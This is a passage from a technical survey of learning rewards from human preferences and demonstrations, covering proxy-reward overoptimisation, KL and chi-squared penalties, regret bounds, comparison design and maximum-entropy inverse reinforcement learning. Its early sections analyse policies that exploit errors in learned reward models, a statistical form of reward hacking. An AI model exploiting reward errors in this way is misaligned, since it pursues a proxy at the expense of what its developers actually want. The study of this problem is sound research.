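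| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log n}$ | $\log n$ | $\sqrt n$ | $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless, best-of-$k$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-$k$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-$k$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, noiseless, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth like $n$ or $\sqrt n$. They are much weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log n}$ over $\log n$, because over this range of $n$ each is close to a linear function of the other, and the fits allow any intercept and slope. The tests favoured $\sqrt{\log n}$ for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, $\log n$ fitted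 slightly better.

The experiments also don't test the mechanism in the theory. If rewards were independent across responses, comparisons on the training prompts would be useless for test responses that nobody had compared, and optimising the proxies would gain nothing. It does produce gains, because the proxies generalise from one response to another. Aouad and colleagues use $p$ to represent this generalisation but don't measure it. The theory also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. Its proxy is the posterior mean of each reward, so the proxy's expected reward equals the true one for every policy, averaged over the assumed distribution of rewards. More optimisation can then flatten the gain but never reduce it. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed must come from proxies that lack this property, for example because they overrate responses unlike those in their training data.

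Finding the peak requires access to the gold reward, but in practice a developer must decide when to stop without it. The experiments used a model as the judge and selected among sampled responses without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and trained policies as future work. In both sets of experiments, the proxies may also have been unable to represent the gold reward exactly, so the measurements may mix the effects of poor coverage and misspecification.

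### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Developers of language models rarely compute a worst-case reward. They usually subtract $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ from the estimated reward instead. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for such penalties, since a policy that stays near the starting policy tends to stay within the data. But Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward, so stopping earlier would have worked as well in their setting.

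The KL penalty does not guarantee that the learned policy is at least as good as the starting policy, as the four-action problem shows. If the starting policy chooses uniformly, its expected reward is −0.45. If $a_2$ has also won its single comparison with $a_3$, the penalised policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$ it puts 94% of its probability on $a_1$ and $a_2$, and its expected reward is −0.88. It is worse than the uniform policy for every positive $\beta$, though the gap shrinks as $\beta$ grows. The pessimistic method with the uniform policy as its reference would, with high probability, do no worse than that policy, because its penalty, unlike the KL penalty, depends on which pairs people compared.

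Even when the comparisons come from the starting policy, KL divergence is a weak measure of coverage. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one half adds only 6.2 nats of KL divergence, less than best-of-8,192 sampling adds. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons would probably not contain that response. If all other responses have equal estimated rewards, overestimating this response's reward by $13.8\,\beta$, or 1.4 at $\beta = 0.1$, is enough to cause the increase.

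*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes adding the chi-squared divergence to the penalty, where

$$1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} .$$

This quantity is closer to a concentrability coefficient. Let $e$ be the error in the estimated reward, with the free constant for each prompt chosen so that $e$ averages zero under $\pi_0$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

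$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \le \sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]} .$$

If both responses in each comparison come from $\pi_0$, the data limit the last factor, so a limit on the chi-squared divergence also limits how much the policy's reward can be overestimated. With a chi-squared penalty of weight 0.1, raising the probability of the one-in-a-million response to one half would require an estimated advantage of about 50,000. The protection weakens if the comparisons come from another policy, and the right weight depends on the size of the reward error, which the developer must estimate.

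Another substitute is to train several reward models and optimise the lowest of their scores, which approximates the worst case over a confidence set using only a few of its members. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and others in which such ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the exploitation of reward errors. An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. Models that start from the same pre-trained network and learn from the same comparisons may all overrate the same unfamiliar response, in which case even the lowest score is too high.

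## Faster rates and the choice of comparisons

The regret bounds for pessimistic policies shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving them takes four times as many comparisons. Regret can fall much faster when the best response is clearly better than the rest, or when the objective penalises divergence from a reference policy. The constants in these faster bounds depend heavily on which pairs people compare, and developers can often choose the pairs.

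### A gap between the best response and the rest

Suppose a prompt has two responses and the better one wins 70% of comparisons, so their true rewards differ by 0.85. The greedy policy picks whichever response has won more often, so it loses reward only when the worse response is ahead. Going from 10 comparisons to 100 cuts the standard error of the estimated difference from 0.69 to 0.22. Expected regret falls from 0.084 to 0.000013, because the chance of picking the worse response shrinks exponentially.

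This is compatible with the lower bound of order $1/\sqrt n$, which allows the reward difference to depend on $n$. With 100 comparisons, the worst-case difference is about 0.15, where the expected regret is 0.034. With 10,000 comparisons, the worst-case difference is about 0.015.

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove an exponential bound for linear rewards with finitely many prompts and actions. They keep each pair's share of the comparisons fixed as $n$ grows. For a prompt $x$ and a suboptimal action $a$, let $z_{x,a}$ be the features of the best action minus those of $a$, and let $\Delta_{x,a}$ be the reward gap between them. The hardness of the problem is

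$$\kappa = \max_{x,\; a \ne \pi^*(x)} \frac{z_{x,a}^\top W^{-1} z_{x,a}}{\Delta_{x,a}^2},$$

where $W$ is again the covariance of the compared feature differences, inverted on the directions they span. The numerator is proportional to the variance of the estimated gap, so $\kappa$ is large when some gap is small or poorly covered. The expected regret of their algorithm, RL-LOW, is at most $\exp(-n/(c\,\kappa))$ once $n$ is large enough, where $c$ depends only on the bound on rewards.

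In the running example, A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If each pair gets half the comparisons, the numerator is 2 for B and 4 for C. The squared gaps are 1.92 and 4.99, so $\kappa = 1.04$ and B is the harder action to rule out.

The theorem requires a consistent instance, meaning that every feature difference between two actions for the same prompt is a linear combination of compared differences. Chen and Tan show that if an instance is not consistent, some other weight vector produces the same data, and no method has vanishing regret under both. The four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues is consistent, but only one comparison gives information about the first feature. Its hardness therefore grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound does not shrink.

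RL-LOW clips each pair's win rate to the range that the reward bound allows, then converts it to log-odds. It estimates every reward difference as a combination of these log-odds, with weights chosen to minimise a proxy for the variance. This is equivalent to fitting $\theta$ to the log-odds by weighted least squares and using the greedy policy. The method needs repeated comparisons of the same pair, because the clipped log-odds from a single comparison show only which option won.

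Maximum likelihood does not need repeats, and the greedy policy under the norm-bounded estimate also has an exponential rate. If $W$ is invertible, multiplying the parameter-error bound for linear rewards by $\|z_{x,a}\|_{W^{-1}}$ and requiring the result to stay below every gap gives

$$P(\text{some prompt gets a wrong action}) \le \exp\!\Big(d - \frac{\gamma^2 n}{C^2\kappa}\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the curvature constant and $C$ is the constant in that bound. Chen and Tan point out that the pessimistic method does not get this rate directly. Its user must choose a failure probability, which would have to be about $e^{-n/\kappa}$, and $\kappa$ depends on the unknown rewards. The greedy policy has no such setting.

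Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound for problems in which one action is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other. For each such problem there is another, at most eight times as hard, such that every method's regrets on the two problems sum to at least $\exp(-n/(c'\kappa))$ for large $n$. The exponent $n/\kappa$ is therefore correct up to a constant factor.

The weakness of the result is that $\kappa$ takes the worst case over all prompts. A single prompt with a gap of 0.01 contributes 10,000 times its numerator, even if the prompt is rare. With many prompts, some near-ties are almost certain, and the exponential rate may set in only at sample sizes too large to reach in practice.

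### When near-ties are rare

Zhan and colleagues allow near-ties but assume that they are rare. In their setting, judges compare single actions by $Q^*(x,a)$, the total reward that follows action $a$ if all later choices are optimal. The soft-margin condition says that the best policy seldom visits states where another action is only slightly worse:

$$P\big(0 < Q^*(x,\pi^*(x)) - Q^*(x,a) < t\big) \le (t/t_0)^\nu \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and } t > 0.$$

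They estimate the advantage of each action, which is $Q^*$ minus its value for the best action, by maximum likelihood and then act greedily. With $n$ comparisons at each of $H$ steps, the regret is at most of order

$$H|\mathcal{A}|\left(\frac{C_{\mathrm{act}}\log(H\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}\right)^{\nu/(\nu+2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of candidate advantages and $C_{\mathrm{act}}$ measures coverage. The rate is $n^{-1/3}$ for $\nu = 1$, $n^{-1/2}$ for $\nu = 2$ and $1/n$ for a fixed gap, which corresponds to $\nu = \infty$. The condition therefore improves on $1/\sqrt n$ only when $\nu > 2$.

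This exponent follows from applying the threshold argument behind Luo and colleagues' regret bound to how often the greedy policy errs. If the mean squared error is $e^2$, balancing $t^\nu$ against $e^2/t^2$ gives $(e^2)^{\nu/(\nu+2)}$, and $e^2$ shrinks like $1/n$.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In a one-step problem, choosing wrongly between actions with similar rewards loses little reward, and the combined argument given earlier yields the better exponent $(\nu+1)/(\nu+2)$. Over several steps, a mistake that seems small can lead to states missing from the data, where the learned policy may do much worse.

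Even with a fixed gap, the rate here is $1/n$ rather than exponential, because a general class can contain candidates that are wrong in only a small fraction $p$ of states. It takes about $1/p$ comparisons to see one of those states.

The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{act}}$ is finite if the data cover the states that the best policy visits and compare its action in each state with every alternative. Comparing actions also avoids the tiny curvature constants that arise with long trajectories. If every candidate advantage lies between −1 and 0, then $\gamma = 0.197$ regardless of the number of steps. But annotators must know how well an action would turn out under optimal play, which is difficult.

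### Why a penalty makes regret quadratic

Recall that with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy for a prompt under a reward $r$ is $\pi_r(a) \propto \pi_0(a)e^{r(a)/\beta}$. Its value is

$$F(r) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The derivative of $F$ with respect to $r(a)$ is $\pi_r(a)$, and its matrix of second derivatives is $1/\beta$ times a covariance matrix. The regret of the policy trained on $\hat r$ is therefore the remainder in a first-order Taylor expansion:

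$$F(r^*) - F(\hat r) - \sum_a \pi_{\hat r}(a)\big(r^*(a)-\hat r(a)\big) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[\hat r(a)-r^*(a)\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the best policy for some reward between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. A small error in the reward shifts the probabilities slightly, and near the optimum a slight shift costs almost nothing. Without the penalty, $F$ is the maximum of the rewards, which has a kink wherever two responses tie. A tiny error there can move all the probability from one response to the other.

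Suppose two responses are equally likely under $\pi_0$, and $\beta = 1$. The best penalised policy gives each response with its Bradley–Terry win probability, and the expected regret is about $1/(2n)$ whatever the reward difference. The table shows expected regret under both objectives after 100 comparisons.

| True reward difference | No penalty | Penalty with $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.034 | 0.005 |
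| 0.85 | 0.000013 | 0.005 |

The penalty removes the slow worst case but also the exponential rate. The two columns also measure regret against different targets. When the true difference is 0.85, the best penalised policy still gives the worse response 30% of the time, which lowers the true reward by 0.255 even with a perfect estimate. Regret under the penalised objective excludes this loss.

### Greedy sampling with a penalty

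In October 2025, Wu and colleagues used this structure to prove that a greedy policy is enough under the penalised objective, with no pessimism or optimism. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio $\pi_r(a)/\pi_0(a)$ lies between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ for every candidate $r$. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy that could turn out to be best. With a fixed dataset and $N$ candidate rewards, they need of order

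$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C_0\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons for a regret of $\varepsilon$, instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. Here $C_0$ is the largest ratio between a pair's probability under $\pi_0$ and its probability in the data.

The variance formula gives a smaller constant. If both responses in each comparison come from $\pi_0$, the regret is at most $e^{1/\beta}/(4\beta)$ times the mean squared error in the reward differences. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates and 10,000 comparisons, this error was at most 0.051, so the regret bound is 0.035 for $\beta = 1$, 0.19 for $\beta = 0.5$ and about 2,800 for $\beta = 0.1$. The bound for $\beta = 0.1$ is useless because the regret never exceeds 2.

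These results are consistent with the failure of the greedy policy in the four-action problem. If $\pi_0$ is uniform there, the action $a_4$ has positive probability but never appears in the data, so $C_0$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Where the data cover $\pi_0$, the penalty stops the policy from concentrating on responses that $\pi_0$ rarely gives. As $\beta$ shrinks, the target approaches the ordinary best policy, this protection weakens, and the constant grows exponentially.

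Wu and colleagues also study learning over $T$ rounds. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from $\pi_0$, asks for a preference, refits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the best penalised policy for the new estimate. The cumulative regret grows only like $\log T$, but the bound also contains the eluder dimension of the reward class. To define it, let $D_i(r,r')$ be the difference between the reward differences that candidates $r$ and $r'$ assign to comparison $i$. Then

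$$U_t^2 = \sup_{r,r'\in\mathcal{R}} \frac{D_t(r,r')^2}{\lambda + \sum_{i<t} D_i(r,r')^2}, \qquad d_E = \sup \sum_{t=1}^T \min\{1, U_t^2\},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant and the last supremum is over all sequences of comparisons. $U_t$ is large if two candidates agree on all past comparisons but disagree on the new one, and $d_E$ roughly counts how often this can happen.

For linear rewards with $d$ weights, $d_E$ is of order $d\log T$, but it can be very large for other classes. For example, if each of a million candidates assigns a reward of 1 to a different response and 0 to all others, nearly every new response can separate two candidates that gave the same rewards to all earlier responses. So $d_E$ is about a million if $T$ is at least that large, although $\log N$ is only 13.8.

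In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the bound for the same algorithm. They proved that its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the probability ratio between any two policies the learner might use is at most $e^{2/\beta}$. The squared error under the current policy is therefore at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times the squared error under any earlier one. The squared errors under the $t-1$ earlier policies sum to order $\log(NT/\delta)$, so their average is of order $\log(NT/\delta)/(t-1)$, and summing over rounds gives the factor $\log T$. The eluder dimension accounts for sequences in which each comparison is unlike all earlier ones, which are unlikely here because prompts always come from the same distribution and the policies never differ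 greatly.

Wang and colleagues also analyse optimistic algorithms, which add a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses. These algorithms have a regret bound of order $d_E/\beta$, up to logarithms, which levels off at $\sqrt{d_E T}$ as the penalty vanishes. The greedy bound is better when $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is smaller than $d_E$. For 5,000 rounds, this quantity is 63 at $\beta = 1$ but about 190,000 at $\beta = 0.2$.

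Experiments do not settle which approach is better at a given $\beta$. Wang and colleagues used a small problem with three prompts, three actions and five candidates, in which the learner observed numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism under strong and moderate penalties, but optimism did better under weak ones. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with preference data, six actions and $\beta=1$, and found that the two approaches performed similarly, with slightly higher regret for greedy sampling. The size of the bonus may explain part of the difference, since a large bonus makes an optimistic learner explore more than necessary.

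### Choosing which pairs to compare

For linear rewards, the uncertainty about a pair with feature difference $z$ is proportional to $z^\top W^{-1}z/n$. A simple rule is to ask next about the pair with the largest value. Comparing a pair once more multiplies the determinant of $nW$ by $1 + z^\top (nW)^{-1}z$, so the rule increases the determinant as much as a single comparison can. In the four-action problem, a developer who followed this rule would soon have repeated the neglected comparison.

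Optimal experimental design fixes in advance the share of comparisons given to each pair. In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the shares that maximise the determinant of $W$ also minimise the largest value of $z^\top W^{-1}z$ over the available pairs. This minimum is $d$. Such a design has a coherence level of 1, the best possible value in Li and Xu's bounds.

This design treats all pairs as equally important, but finding the best action can require comparing some pairs more often than others. In the example with A, B and C, suppose judges can compare only A with B and B with C. Raising the share of A–B comparisons from 50% to 62% lowers the hardness $\kappa$ from 1.04 to 0.85. Calculating this split requires the reward gaps, which are unknown beforehand, so in practice one has to adjust the shares as answers arrive.

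Optimistic exploration directs comparisons towards responses that might be best. In the linear simulations of Wu and colleagues, it adds a bonus proportional to the uncertainty of a response's features relative to the average features under $\pi_0$. The pessimistic method subtracts the same term as a penalty. Optimism makes sense when the learner can collect more data, because choosing an overrated response produces comparisons that correct its estimated reward. With a fixed dataset, there are no new comparisons to correct the estimate.

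Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two principles. They consider cases such as intensive care, where a developer has recorded trajectories and can question experts but cannot try out new policies. One option is to ask experts about pairs of recorded trajectories, either at random or where the plausible reward functions disagree most. Their own method, Sim-OPRL, asks about simulated trajectories instead:

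1. Fit a model of the environment to the recorded trajectories, and treat poorly covered transitions pessimistically.
2. For each reward function that fits the answers so far, find the best policy in this model.
3. Among these policies, choose the two whose trajectories the plausible reward functions disagree about most.
4. Simulate one trajectory from each, ask an expert which is better, and refit the reward.

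The regret bound for queries about recorded trajectories contains a reward concentrability coefficient, which can be very large for whole trajectories. The bound for Sim-OPRL does not contain this coefficient, because its queries cover the policies that might be best. The table gives the average number of queries needed to come within 20 points of the optimum on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Environment | Recorded, random | Recorded, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL |
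|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a small example) | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| MiniGrid four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| Sepsis simulation | not reached | 642 | 225 |

Simulation cannot make up for a poor environment model. If model errors alone contribute $\varepsilon_T$ to the regret, the number of queries needed for a regret of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_T)^2$. For a target regret of 20 points, model errors that contribute 10 points quadruple the number of queries compared with a perfect model. Pace and colleagues also tested a method that runs its policies in the real environment, and it needed only 75 queries for the sepsis task.

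### Near-equal and far-apart responses

Developers also have to decide how different the two responses in a comparison should be. Suppose the reward is $\theta\phi$, where $\phi$ is a single feature. If the true reward difference between two responses is $\Delta$, comparing them gives information about the relative size of $\theta$ proportional to $\Delta^2\sigma'(\Delta)$. One can use this to calculate how many comparisons are needed to reduce the standard error of $\hat\theta$ to 10% of $\theta$.

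| True reward difference | Better response wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 10,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 4,700 |

Estimating the reward takes more comparisons when the paired responses are nearly equal, because judges' answers are close to coin flips, or when they are far apart, because judges rarely prefer the worse response, which is the informative outcome. The best pairs lie in between, but finding them requires a rough idea of the reward.

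Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, bound a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two random responses from a test distribution $Q$ correctly. The bound uses the margin, which is the true reward difference $\Delta^*$ between the two responses, and the connectivity of the data,

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}} = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{R}} \frac{\text{mean squared disagreement between } f \text{ and } g \text{ on compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ under } Q}.$$

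The disagreement between $f$ and $g$ on a pair is the gap between the reward differences they assign to it. When connectivity is low, two candidates can nearly agree on every compared pair and still differ a lot on the test distribution. For free scores, connectivity corresponds to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, and for linear rewards it corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

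If the class contains the true reward, then with high probability, for every threshold $k > 0$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge P_Q\big(|\Delta^*|\ge k\big) - \frac{D\cdot\mathrm{Comp}_n}{k^2\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}},$$

where $D$ is a constant and $\mathrm{Comp}_n$ measures the size of the class relative to the data. The proof is another threshold argument, since the model can misrank a pair only if its error is at least as large as the margin. The denominator combines a squared margin with coverage, much as the hardness $\kappa$ does. The complexity term typically shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound probably understates how quickly more data helps.

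Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors with 16 items and a small neural network as the true reward. Replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ranks, which keeps the order but enlarges the smallest margins, raised accuracy most when data were scarce. They then varied how strongly the choice of comparisons favored losing responses with high or low scores. A strong bias in either direction lowered connectivity. Accuracy was consistently low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

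The second experiment is weaker evidence about far-apart responses than it seems. To keep the true reward fixed, a response's probability of being drawn as the winner must be proportional to $e^{r^*}$ times its probability of being drawn as the loser. So when almost all losers come from the bottom of the range, most winners do too. The extremes therefore test the effect of comparisons that cover only a few responses, not the effect of comparing responses that are far apart.

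In another test, they multiplied the true reward by different constants and chose the losers to maximise connectivity. Connectivity improved at every scale, but accuracy improved only at large scales, where margins were wide. At small scales, the answers were too noisy for better connectivity to help.

They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on prompts from UltraFeedback, with labels from a separate reward model.

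| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy needs both wide margins and high connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish this, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF also did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The margins are hard to interpret because they come from the fitted models. A reward difference of 10 implies a win rate of 99.995%, far above the measured accuracies, so these margins may mostly reflect the scale at which training stopped. Connectivity is more practical because it depends only on which pairs are compared, so a developer can calculate it before paying anyone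 to judge them.

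## Estimating rewards from demonstrations

A demonstration records what a person did but not the alternatives, so the analyst has to specify them, whereas in a pairwise comparison the developer chooses which two options to show. Analysts usually assume that the person chose among everything that was possible from the same starting state. For example, they treat a recorded drive to work as one choice among all the routes to work. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward from such records.

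### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Suppose that every action leads to one known next state. Let $f(\tau)$ be the sum of the features $\phi(x_t,a_t)$ along a trajectory, so that its total reward is $\theta^\top f(\tau)$, and let $\mathcal{T}(x_0)$ be the set of trajectories available from the starting state $x_0$. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed the model

$$P_\theta(\tau \mid x_0) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z_\theta(x_0)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x_0) = \sum_{\tau'\in\mathcal{T}(x_0)} e^{\theta^\top f(\tau')} .$$

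This is the first stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking, in which the judge picks the best option and leaves the rest unranked. With only two trajectories, it is the Bradley–Terry model.

The model is called maximum entropy because, of all distributions over trajectories with a given average of $f$, it has the largest entropy $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$. The derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier $\theta$ for the constraint on the average and another, $\nu$, for the total probability. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta^\top f(\tau) + \nu = 0$, so $p(\tau)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}$. Trajectories with equal reward are therefore equally likely.

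The average log-likelihood of $n$ demonstrations is $\frac1n\sum_i [\theta^\top f(\tau_i) - \log Z_\theta(x_i)]$, where $x_i$ is the starting state of $\tau_i$. The derivative of $\log Z_\theta$ is the expected value of $f$ under the model, so the gradient is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big( f(\tau_i) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}[f(\tau)] \Big),$$

the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. The second derivative is minus the average covariance of $f$ under the model, so the log-likelihood is concave.

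The earlier three-state example has two paths from Start to End, one direct and one through Middle. With a discount factor of 0.9 and features of 0.2, 1 and 0.8, the discounted feature total is 1.1 through Middle and 0.8 on the direct path. If 82 of 100 demonstrations go through Middle, the observed average is $0.82 \times 1.1 + 0.18 \times 0.8 = 1.046$.

| Weight $\theta$ | Predicted share through Middle | Expected features | Observed minus expected |
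|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.950 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 71% | 1.013 | 0.033 |
| 5.05 | 82% | 1.046 | 0 |
| 8 | 92% | 1.075 | −0.029 |

The estimate is 5.05, with a standard error of 0.87. The true weight in that example was 5. If all 100 demonstrations had gone through Middle, no finite weight would have matched the observed average, another case of the separation problem.

Longer tasks have too many trajectories to list. With four actions and 20 steps there are about a trillion. The sum can be computed backwards instead, one state at a time, from

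$$V(x) = \log\sum_a e^{r(x,a) + V(x')},$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows action $a$ and $V$ is zero at the end. The value at the start is $\log Z_\theta(x_0)$, and the model's probability of action $a$ in state $x$ is $e^{r(x,a)+V(x')-V(x)}$. A forward pass with these probabilities shows how often the model visits each state, which gives the expected features.

### Random transitions

When actions have random outcomes, the demonstrator chooses actions but not trajectories. If we keep the formula and multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions, we treat lucky outcomes as if the demonstrator had chosen them. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 6, and another gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble averages only 5, but its total weight is $\frac12e^{10}+\frac12e^{0} \approx 11{,}014$, compared with $e^6 \approx 403$ for the certain reward.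 The formula therefore predicts that the demonstrator takes the gamble 96% of the time.

The remedy is to average the values of the possible next states before exponentiating:

$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')], \qquad V(x) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(x,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid x) = e^{Q(x,a)-V(x)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Now the gamble has a value of 5 against 6, and the model predicts that people take it 27% of the time. This version requires the transition probabilities, or a simulator to estimate the averages from.

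### A reward problem around a policy problem

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write the estimation as two nested problems. The outer one chooses the reward under which the expert's actions are most probable, and the inner one finds the policy that goes with each reward:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big[r_\theta(x_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid x_t))\big].$$

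Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. The softmax policy above solves the inner problem. $L$ gives later decisions less weight, whereas an ordinary likelihood would weight every decision equally. If the model is correct, the true reward still maximises $L$.

The discounting makes the gradient simple. Substituting $\log\pi_\theta = Q - V$ and the formula for $Q$ into $L$ leaves a sum in which each $V$ cancels against the next, so that

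$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_\theta(x_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}[V_\theta(x_0)].$$

$V_\theta(x_0)$ is the best value the inner problem can reach. Because the policy is already optimal, a small change in the reward affects this value only directly, and the effect through the policy is zero to first order. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(x_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(x_t,a_t).$$

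For linear rewards, this is again observed minus expected features.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that, for linear rewards, this problem is the dual of finding the policy with the highest discounted entropy among those that match the expert's expected features. The weights $\theta$ are the multipliers on the matching constraints. The maximum of $L$ equals minus the maximum entropy (the theorem as printed lacks the minus sign). In the two-path example, the maximum of $L$ is −0.47 and the maximum entropy is 0.47.

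Older algorithms solve the inner problem afresh each time the reward changes, which is slow for large tasks. Zeng and colleagues instead take one step on each problem in turn:

1. Compute $Q$ for the current policy under the current reward, counting entropy as part of the reward.
2. Update the policy to $\pi(a\mid x) \propto e^{Q(x,a)}$.
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy.
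4. Add to $\theta$ a small multiple of the discounted reward gradients along the expert's trajectory minus those along the policy's.

The policy can lag behind the reward, in which case step 4 uses trajectories from the wrong policy. The proof shows that this lag stays small if the reward changes slowly, because each policy update shrinks the error in $Q$ by a factor $\gamma$, while each reward update adds an error proportional to the change in $\theta$. With $T$ iterations and a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the average squared gradient of $L$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, and so does the average error in the policy's log-probabilities.

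This guarantee concerns optimisation and does not ensure that the true reward is found. The rate is in terms of iterations and does not specify how many demonstrations are needed. The guarantee also assumes exact values of $Q$ and a reward whose gradient changes smoothly with the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. For nonlinear rewards, the gradient of $L$ can be zero at a point that is not a maximum, such as the saddle point of the earlier two-weight network. For linear rewards, $L$ is concave, so every point where its gradient is zero is a global maximum, but rewards that differ only by potential shaping may attain the same maximum.

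Zeng and colleagues ran their main experiments on five simulated robots, with a single expert trajectory for each. They tested one version whose reward depends only on the state and another whose reward also depends on the action. The table shows average scores over six random seeds. Behaviour cloning fits a policy directly to the expert's actions, and f-IRL fits a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state.

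| Task | Behaviour cloning | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood, state only | Maximum likelihood, state and action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

On each task, the better of the two versions beats f-IRL, but by less than 3% on four of the five tasks, and neither version is best on all five. Behaviour cloning does much worse, in large part because the other methods could train in the simulator while it had only one trajectory to learn from.

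A transfer test comes closer to measuring the reward itself. Zeng and colleagues estimated a state-only reward from an expert controlling one version of the Ant robot, then used it to train a policy for a disabled version. That policy scored 188, compared with 156 using f-IRL's reward, 130 using the reward from an adversarial method called AIRL, and 320 using the true reward. So the estimated reward was useful in the new environment, but the policy trained on it scored only 59% as high as the one trained on the true reward.

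### How many demonstrations

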